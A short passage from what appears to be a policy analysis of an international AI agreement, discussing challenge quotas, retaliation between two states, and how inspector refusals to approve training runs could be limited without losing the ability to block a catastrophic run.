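The same limit weakens the threat of retaliation. If State A has used both of its challenges by June, State B can file in July knowing that State A cannot file a challenge in return before January. The agreement could give State A an extra challenge whenever someone files against it, but that would write retaliation into the rules, and a state that files an honest challenge would face it too.

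Under the MIRI draft, a quota would have to cover both vetoes and unsigned forms, since the two powers would use these to cause delay. An inspector's silence could count as approval after 30 days, and each unexplained refusal could count against the inspector's national allowance. Scher and colleagues would presumably object that a state with no refusals left might be unable to block a catastrophic run. The quota would therefore have to exclude refusals backed by evidence, and someone other than the two governments would have to decide which refusals qualified.
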